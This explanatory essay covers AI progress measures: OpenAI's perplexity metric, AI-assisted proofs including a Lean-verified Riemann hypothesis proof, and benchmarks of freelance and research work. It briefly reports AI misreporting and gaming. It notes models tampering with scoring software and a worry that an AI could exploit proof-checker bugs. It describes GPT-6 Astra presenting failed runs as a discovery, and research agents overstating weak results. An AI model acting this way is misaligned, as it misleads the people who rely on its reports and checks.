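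The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means that OpenAI could compress the same code into a file about 23 per cent smaller with the newer model than with GPT-3.5, because a program that can guess most of a file needs to store only the corrections. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 per cent to 47 per cent. (This is a geometric average, which low probabilities pull down strongly.) Over a passage of 100 tokens, the newer model would typically give the correct text a probability about ten billion times higher than GPT-3.5 would.

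Pachocki thinks this measure will stay useful after particular tests become obsolete. GPT-2 would have failed nearly everything on a modern test, and GPT-4 saturated most of the tests used for GPT-2, but both can predict text. He concedes that code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data, so his series starts with GPT-3.5.

He also acknowledges a large gap in the measure, which is that reasoning step by step greatly improves what a model can do but doesn't lower its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI as thezvi, points out that GPT-5.2 predicts code little better on OpenAI's graph than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from reasoning.

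Perplexity and Epoch's index therefore show AI speeding up at different times. Epoch's index began to rise faster in 2024, while OpenAI's perplexity was hardly moving. Perplexity then fell steeply in 2026, but up to September the index kept rising at roughly the same pace as in the previous two years. Pachocki attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and spending on computers, and less to AI's contribution to its own development. Anyone who watched only perplexity from 2023 to 2025 would have thought AI was stuck, while its time horizon was growing from minutes to hours.

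Measurement error may also explain part of the graph's shape. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he reports that the AI researcher Toby Ord is worried about it and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, after GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a new tokenizer can raise a model's log-perplexity even if the model is no worse. If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the graph might understate the progress made after GPT-4.

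The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Suppose one model has a log-perplexity of 0.80 with tokens that average 4 bytes of text, and another has 0.75 with tokens that average 3.5 bytes. Converting both figures to bits of information per byte gives 0.29 for the first model and 0.31 for the second, so the first predicts the text better even though its log-perplexity is higher.

Microsoft avoided this because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use the same sample of code. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. He suggested using bits per byte to compare models from companies with different tokenizers. Such comparisons would also need a shared text that none of the models had trained on, which may be difficult to arrange if the text is one company's private code.

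According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind say that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate. A model that predicts flawed code perfectly will reproduce the flaws. Pachocki himself says that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, but he values it because new abilities have appeared in the past as it fell.

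Equal steps are an even bigger problem for perplexity than for Epoch's index. No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable, such as the names they choose for variables. Nobody knows how low the score can go. If the floor is 0.5, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 removed 47 per cent of the error that models could remove. If the floor is 0.7, it removed 79 per cent, and models could never reach 0.68. Pachocki expects gains in perplexity to shrink near the floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. That may be true, but it would make the measure harder to interpret when people most needed it.

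The link between particular values and particular abilities is also weaker than the table suggests. Pachocki says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which values. Mowshowitz accepts his account of the mathematical results but notes that almost everything about AI improves over time, so any two measures will tend to move together. The fall in perplexity may not have caused the leap in mathematics. The expectation of new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 is a genuine forecast, but it is hard to prove wrong because Pachocki doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

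He nevertheless proposes that companies agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should begin.

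## Research mathematics in 2025 and 2026

By September 2026 AI had solved all of Epoch's hardest mathematics problems, but many others remain unsolved. These make a good test because no model can have seen the answers in training. In less than two years, AI went from contests for teenagers to a problem that had been open since 1859.

### From medals to open problems

In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 began to do extremely well on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, remembers this as the moment when people who had done such contests realized that everything was about to change. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal,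 though some human contestants solved all six. The competition's graders marked DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI asked former medalists to mark its model's.

One of the first reports of AI solving a research problem came in December 2025, when the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt said that GPT-5 had solved an open problem in algebraic geometry without human help. Peer review was still pending, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*.

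On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a better-known conjecture. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls the disproof the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, treat the disproof as fact, although they are critical of AI proofs in general.

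In July Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to which any system of polynomials that meets a certain condition can be run backwards. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians have verified the result. A single counterexample is enough to disprove such a conjecture, and a computer can quickly check whether a given system meets the condition but sends two different inputs to the same output.

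In September OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of a fluid can break down. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, published their own proof that a smooth outside force can make some equations of fluid flow break down. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the two had worked on the problem for almost a year with a lot of help from Claude and OpenAI's models. Buckmaster alleged that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude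 proved Riemann Hypothesis* in the Hindustan Times.

The status of the Navier–Stokes problem is less clear than that of the Jacobian conjecture. *Understanding AI* writes that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on November 20. Around the same time, *Hindustan Times* still counted the Poincaré conjecture as the only solved Millennium problem.

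On October 6, OpenAI released results on hundreds of open problems. The mathematician Häggström (2026) reports 722 manuscripts in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, while Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. In November, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that several AI results had needed retraction, all of them without Lean proofs. The October results that have Lean proofs are therefore more reliable than those that don't.

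### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, are divisible only by 1 and themselves. They gradually thin out, from a quarter of the numbers up to 100 to only 7.8 per cent of those up to a million. Aaronson suggests imagining that each number x is prime with probability 1/ln(x), independently of the others. This predicts about 78,627 primes up to a million, about 130 more than the true number, 78,498. According to the Riemann hypothesis, the error in estimating the number of primes up to n never grows much faster than the square root of n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

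Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which for any s greater than 1 is:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

He extended this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros, and at infinitely many other points. Each of the other zeros adds a ripple to the count of primes up to n. If a zero has real part r, its ripple is roughly n^r in size. The hypothesis is that r is ½ for all of these nontrivial zeros.

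One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", showing that r is never more than 7/8. There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes up to 10^24. Leaving out constants and slower-growing factors, a zero at 7/8 could throw the estimate of that number off by 10^21, or about 5 per cent. If every zero were at ½, the error would be about 10^12, or one part in 18 billion. Aaronson nevertheless thinks that the October result had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have. In November *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gave another proof of a result of this kind and cited OpenAI's manuscripts.

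### Who contributed what

Alpöge is a number theorist who won the Morgan Prize for student research and was a junior fellow at Harvard. He worked on the Riemann proof with an unreleased version of Claude from October 6 to November 16, 2026. He says that he chose the approach and guided Claude to a promising setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

The approach goes back to a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov, who worked in a simpler setting, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. He built a polynomial that is zero many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero m times at each solution, there are at most d/m solutions. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 with 10 zeros at each solution allows at most 100 solutions.

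Mathematicians detect repeated zeros with derivatives, which whole numbers don't have, so repeated zeros have no obvious equivalent among the whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea for the chain's length, which is √X for a sum over primes up to X. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's prediction that this suggestion would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of the proof as a conflict between size and divisibility. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 but lies between −1,000 and 1,000 must be zero.

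Alpöge also wrote that he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them might make no sense. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one does not fully understand, according to a newspaper report in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Steven Strogatz of Cornell thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role and compared him to a skillful jockey on a very fast horse.

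This division of credit is based mainly on the account of one participant, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical explanation was false. None of this affects whether the proof is correct, because checking it doesn't require trusting Alpöge or Claude.

### Seventeen million lines

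Alpöge released 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, instead of an ordinary paper. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written. He said a prose version had passed 250,000 pages. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later apologized for a joke about that figure.

The code proves the Riemann hypothesis and four theorems that extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The four extensions don't cover the broader families of functions that mathematicians often include in the "generalized" Riemann hypothesis.

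Volunteers began testing the files at once. Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that checks each step against fixed logical rules, and other programmers have written their own kernels. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the checks Rubinstein ran at the University of Waterloo. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) summarizes checks by Andrew Sutherland at MIT and by a community project. *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mint, 2026) quotes the joint statement of the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.

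| Who | Checks on the original proof | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean and Mathlib communities | Whether the code states the real hypothesis; several kernels run on an exported copy, in case the original files contained malicious code | "Full confidence" on November 21 |
| Rubinstein | Compiled every file; listed the axioms; replayed every file through Lean's kernel; ran an independent kernel on the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems need | No errors on November 21 |
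| Sutherland and the community project | Compared the Mathlib files with the official ones; rebuilt the proof on an isolated system; ran four independent kernels; compared the theorems with Mathlib's statements | No errors, but some long runs had not finished on November 22 |

On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable version of about 300,000. At 50 lines a page, the shorter version is about 1,500 pages, compared with 340,000 for the earlier proof. The next day Rubinstein reported that six kernels had accepted the shorter version after a five-hour run. His computers did not allow the sandbox that normally isolates such a test, but Sutherland ran the test in one and got the same result. Because the statements are identical, the new proof establishes the theorems even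 if the remaining runs on the earlier one never finish.

### What a proof checker can certify

A formal proof breaks an argument into tiny steps, such as concluding "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". A program can check these steps regardless of the argument's subject or how anyone found it. If the program works correctly, it can certify that a theorem follows from the axioms. Rubinstein found that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

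Aaronson points out that bugs in Lean's kernel have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining ones. His worry is reasonable, since models have already tampered with the software that scores them. But Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that different kernels are written in different languages and are unlikely to share a bug. Two of the kernels that accepted the Riemann proof also come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

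A checker also doesn't verify that a theorem means what its title suggests. In a Lean forum discussion of ways to trick Lean (Rute and Hernández, 2025), Hernández distinguished a proof that exploits the software from a proof of the wrong theorem. If someone defined "non-trivial zero" so that no number qualified, the Riemann hypothesis would follow in a line or two, and every kernel would accept the proof.

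Alpöge could not have done this easily, because he used a definition that was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll had described the formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). After the announcement, people checked the definitions again by hand. Volunteers also combined the proof with older Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This would probably have failed if the definition had been wrong. Sutherland put the chance that anything was fishy at "approximately zero".

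By early December people had only partly explained why the theorem is true, which no checker can do. Rubinstein's guide had reached 265 pages and reduced the proof to thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright. Root.cz describes two complete expositions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but AI did much of the work on both, and no independent person had reviewed either in full by December 1. On November 29 Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of functions. Its Lean code takes three published theorems as given, and reviewers still had to confirm that the code states them correctly.

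On December 2 Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a six-page note she wrote with help from ChatGPT. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), she considers a weighted sum over certain primes, sampled at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256, ...). If the sum never grows faster than a stated rate, the hypothesis must be true, because a zero in the wrong place would make it grow faster. The note doesn't prove that the sum stays within that rate, which is the hardest part and still requires the Lean proof.

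The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". They require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

### A missed forecast

Shortly before the announcement, the central estimate on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was that someone would resolve the hypothesis in about 2035, down from the 2040s in July. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 only a month earlier. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

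Recent evidence had been mixed. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new result on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved" than a week before. The quasi-Riemann result followed in October. The night before Alpöge's announcement, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he advised against being sure of such things.

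Forecasters with a central date of 2035 had not necessarily ruled out 2026, and events with a 10 per cent chance do sometimes happen. Mowshowitz adds that many people on Metaculus don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. The miss is more significant because the estimate had already moved several years earlier since July and was still much too late. Forecasters who react fully to news should not need to keep moving their dates in the same direction.

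One explanation is that the problem was easier than people thought. Nate Soares, in a reply Häggström quotes, accepts this but worries that radically better AI algorithms may also be easier to find than expected. Tao prizes the hypothesis because, as he said in March, a solution would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof seems to contain such a connection, between the distribution of primes and the theory of elliptic curves and theta functions, which makes it hard to dismiss as luck with an easy problem.

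Some people then overcorrected. Within about a week, the probability on a prediction market that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to over 50 per cent. That problem asks whether every puzzle whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz, who rates AI's abilities highly, thought 5 per cent was too low but called the jump an overreaction.

### Whether the proof is a sign of superintelligence

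Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, while Wang argued more carefully that it is approaching. Wang thinks that most work requires far less intelligence than the Riemann hypothesis, so AI's remaining gaps in other fields are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". His best evidence is that after 2024, models that were good at contest mathematics then became good at programming and cybersecurity.

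But the missing parts may be most of the job. Even a drug researcher who reasons brilliantly has to wait for trial results, and a new employee may need months to learn how a company works. Wang also ranks tasks by how much intelligence people need for them, and AI has often learned the tasks in a different order.

LeCun made that objection using the example of driving, and added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. Readers quoted by NDTV replied that a 17-year-old learner has had 17 years of training, and that self-driving cars already carry passengers. LeCun could answer that the cars have had billions of hours of driving data, far more than any teenager. His examples are good evidence that AI learns less efficiently than people, but weaker evidence about whether it is better at intellectual work.

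Gary Marcus objects more directly. In 2024 he accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis. He now points to Alpöge's guidance, the role of Lean, and how few fields allow such reliable checks.

Claude's failure in August gives some support to Marcus's point about guidance, since the proof came after Alpöge, an expert, had worked with it for six weeks. But the model may have improved in the meantime, and OpenAI had published its October results, so nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to Alpöge. Alpöge also says he could not keep up at the end. If so, an expert had to choose the direction but could no longer judge the work himself.

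Lean matters because a single error can invalidate a long proof. If each of the 17 million lines had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncaught error, the proof would have about 17 errors on average, and the chance of having none would be about one in 24 million. With Lean, Claude could detect a wrong step and try again. History and business strategy have no comparable check, so the proof provides little evidence that AI could build equally long arguments in those fields. *Understanding AI* suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

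Yudkowsky replies to this kind of argument that the methods should work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. If so, AI might need only a few checkable fields to become much better at the rest. This depends heavily on how checkable AI research is, since an experiment on a large model costs far more than running a Lean file.

De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should do more than establish that a statement is true. They think it must also be intelligible, so that mathematicians can share its ideas and build on them, and must let any competent person check the argument without relying on somebody else's word. They admit that human proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, but they think that mathematicians can find and repair these because they understand the proofs.

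Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the Lean checks, so accepting the result doesn't mean simply trusting Anthropic. De Toffoli and Duede could fairly answer that running a program gives a reason to believe the theorem but doesn't explain why it is true. Their case for calling the triumph "empty" will depend partly on what happens to the expositions. If mathematicians can eventually teach the proof to students, the objection will apply only to the proof's first form. If AI produces thousands of such proofs faster than people can study them, the objection will become more important, but it will concern AI's value for human understanding rather than its ability.

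### How obvious the gap is

The proof comes closest to satisfying the first of the three meanings of "obvious", that a fair comparison would show a clear gap. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis, and Alpöge and Claude proved it in six weeks. But this compares people working without AI to a person working with it, so it doesn't show that Claude would have succeeded without Alpöge.

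There may also be a human proof. On November 20 mathematicians released a draft of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, considered it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo said it was not fit for submission. If he can complete it, AI won't have been necessary to prove the hypothesis, though it will still have been far faster.

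Experts agree about the theorem but disagree about its implications for AI. On the first day, James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct. By December 1 nobody had documented a serious error in it. Häggström writes that solving mathematical problems is no longer primarily a human activity, but Marcus and LeCun do not accept a similar conclusion about intelligence in general.

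The proof doesn't let ordinary people see AI's superiority for themselves. Aaronson's nine-year-old son said he wasn't surprised that AI had proved the hypothesis, but he was taking his father's word for it. Even most mathematicians rely on the proof checkers for now.

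## What deployed systems do and fail to do

Mathematicians can usually state exactly what has to be proved in an open problem, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Most paid work has neither advantage, and whoever does it often has to notice that a client's request is vague or that a file is missing.

Test makers usually remove such problems so that every system starts from the same instructions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three tests of paid digital work, including GDPval. They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but argue that even a very high score would not mean AI could take over a whole profession, because the tests' tasks are too self-contained.

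### Twenty steps in a row

A longer job gives an AI more chances to go wrong, even if it knows what to do. Suppose a job has 20 steps, every step has to succeed, and a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another. An AI that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes the whole job about 36 per cent of the time (0.95^20). At 99 per cent per step, it finishes about 82 per cent of the time. A gain of four percentage points on a test of single steps would therefore more than double the number of finished jobs.

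This assumes that nobody ever catches a mistake. Suppose instead that someone checks each step, never raises a false alarm, and gives the AI one more try whenever the check finds an error. If the AI succeeds with probability p and the check catches a share c of the errors, the chance of getting a step right becomes:

p + (1 − p) × c × p

| Share of errors caught | 20 steps at 95% each | 20 steps at 99% each |
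|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 82% |
| Half | 59% | 90% |
| Nine in ten | 86% | 98% |

The less reliable AI with a good enough check finishes more jobs than the more reliable one without a check. But the formula also assumes that the AI's second attempt is as likely to succeed as its first and that mistakes are independent. If an AI misunderstands the client at the first step, it may do the other 19 steps perfectly and still not produce what the client wanted. A second copy of the same model may approve the result because it misunderstands the client in the same way.

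### Complete freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test built by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. It consists of 240 whole projects that freelancers on the hiring site Upwork had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's, and the main score is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

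The test leaves out projects that needed physical labor, long-term evaluation or direct contact with the client. It is still much closer to real work than a set of short questions, and AI did very badly on it at first.

| Model | Projects at least as good as the freelancer's |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
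| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The first three scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the others from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page that shows the company's new model at its best. Part of the early rise came from better software around the models. The Center gave its newer agents a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project.

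The agents did not always save money. The Center let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. A client who spent that much on every project would have paid about $950 per acceptable result, more than the average project's price of $633. The actual cost was lower because most projects finished within the limit, but someone would also have had to find the one result in six that was good enough.

Finding the flaws in these systems' work takes some care. In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude. In another, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it delivered. The 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

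The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge to grade the projects, and adjusted it until it accepted about as many of the older models' projects as people did. The judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3 per cent, though it still ranked the models almost correctly. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, and AI judges are bad at this for the same reason AI workers are. But the Center's researchers found that AI criticism helped during the work itself. Agents overrated their own work, and delivered better results when a separate agent kept sending it back with criticisms.

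AI's success rate on the index was flat or rose slightly with the time a project had taken a person. If every extra step carried the same risk, as a literal reading of the 20-step calculation implies, the rate should have fallen. Models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

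One hard step can explain this. If an AI succeeds 99 per cent of the time on each of 19 steps in a job, but only 10 per cent of the time on the one remaining step, it finishes about 8 per cent of jobs. Making the 19 easy steps perfect would raise that to 10 per cent. For such jobs, which steps an AI can do matters more than how many, so it could improve greatly on most tests without becoming much more useful.

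### Sixty-five per cent of a job

Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's work, including planning experiments and designing graphics. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. They said they would still have rejected or sent back every piece of that work if a person had submitted it.

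Astra's pilot experiment shows why meeting most of the requirements does not deserve most of the credit. The experiment was supposed to test other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models, and anyone who didn't know how the experiment worked might have believed it. A reader who trusted the other 78 per cent of the runs would still have reached the wrong conclusion.

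A similar gap appears in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of long professional tasks whose results a program can check. The leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, averaged 77.4 per cent but passed only 45.9 per cent of the tasks.

AI can save time before it is good enough to work alone. Suppose a task takes a person an hour and checking an attempt takes 15 minutes. Letting AI try first saves time on average if more than one attempt in four is acceptable, even if the person has to start again after every failure. If checking takes 50 minutes, more than five attempts in six have to be acceptable.

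Once AI passes the threshold reliably, people can check its work less closely. Epoch removed making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round, including the two in its title, met the standard for an employee.

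### Research with no score to improve

Agents have beaten human experts at AI research tasks where the goal is to improve a single number, such as how fast a small language model trains. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the agent must decide for itself what counts as an answer.

Claude Opus 4.8 was given the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, additional computing power for experiments, and full internet access. It couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them. The papers' authors then reviewed its work as they would any other submission.

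The agents did all the engineering without help, and the directions they first proposed were close to those the authors had taken. But both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and stopped with more than half the money unspent.

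The agents had to ask AI reviewers for comments, and these reviewers found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats to what they had already written. In the 20-step calculation, catching an error nearly fixes it because a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Here the agents were told about the faults but didn't find a better approach.

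The two rejections are uncertain evidence of the papers' quality. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Conference reviewing is also erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. But the reviewers in this study were confident, and the faults they describe don't sound like matters of taste. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Both models are now out of date, and Fable 5.2 completes about five times as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8 did.

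### More code than finished software

Programmers usually propose a change to a shared program in a pull request, which a colleague reviews before accepting it. AI can write changes very quickly, but that doesn't speed up the review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company with a "2x mandate" over time.

Reviewing AI's code may also take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. If a company used AI to double its pull requests and reviewed them all, its reviewers would face about 2.2 times as many rounds. According to another study it cites, many AI-written pull requests get no review. This saves reviewers time but leaves any mistakes for users to find.

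MIT Sloan reported in September that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases by only 30 per cent. There was no corresponding increase in downloads.

These figures could arise even if AI's code is good. If writing code were 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast while the rest, such as deciding what to build and testing it, took as long as before, releases would rise by about 30 per cent. But some of the extra activity may have been worth little, and the lack of extra downloads suggests that users were not waiting for more software. The three numbers alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

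The freelance market has not shown AI simply replacing people either. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand shifted between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies would like customers to see AI as creating work for freelancers, so independent data would be more persuasive.

### Why abilities are so uneven

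Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, described AI's abilities as "spiky" at a conference covered by NDTV. He considered AI already superintelligent in many ways at mathematics, though it could still lack common sense. Despite this unevenness, he thought superintelligence might be only a year to 18 months away.

Feedback probably accounts for much of it, since models can practice checkable tasks much as AlphaZero practiced chess. Nobody can tell a model thousands of times a day whether it chose a worthwhile research question, because the answer may take months and experts may disagree about it. At Epoch, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment or picking up a style from examples.

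Training material matters too. Models can learn from the vast amounts of mathematics and code that people have published, but not from a company's unwritten habits. A new employee picks those up by working there. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which suggests that a 2025 model was badly equipped to do the same. An agent can write notes for itself, but they only partly make up for this.

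Some of the unevenness comes from using humans as the standard. Someone who reasons well about her friends but can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in her head doesn't seem uneven to other people, because they are the same. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that it was easier to get computers to do well on adult reasoning tests than to give them the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old. He suggested that perception and movement had been evolving for far longer than reasoning, so people do these things without noticing how hard they are.

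### Cars and robots

LeCun's two examples, driving and household chores, both involve the physical world. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities, so AI can drive. He claimed that no car can drive itself in all conditions, which is also true, since these services run in areas their operators have chosen and prepared for. Human drivers can't handle all conditions either, but a teenager who learned in Phoenix can drive in Boston the next day without a company preparing the city for her. The example is therefore better evidence about AI's ability to adapt to new places than about its driving skill.

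The newest evidence on robots comes from Fable 5.2, the model that leads the Remote Labor Index. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims substantial progress in robotics. In Anthropic's own test on RoboDojo, where an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, against 27.6 for Fable 5.1 and 29.8 for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built to control robots on this test. The company also released a video of real robots under Fable's control solving a puzzle cube, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing a picture (quoted by thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Anthropic says Fable had no specific training for some of these kinds of task.

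LeCun's claim about robots may well still be true, because an eight-year-old who clears a table in a stranger's house has to deal with objects and rooms that nobody arranged for a demonstration. But the gain in one model generation was large enough that it is risky to assume the claim will stay true.

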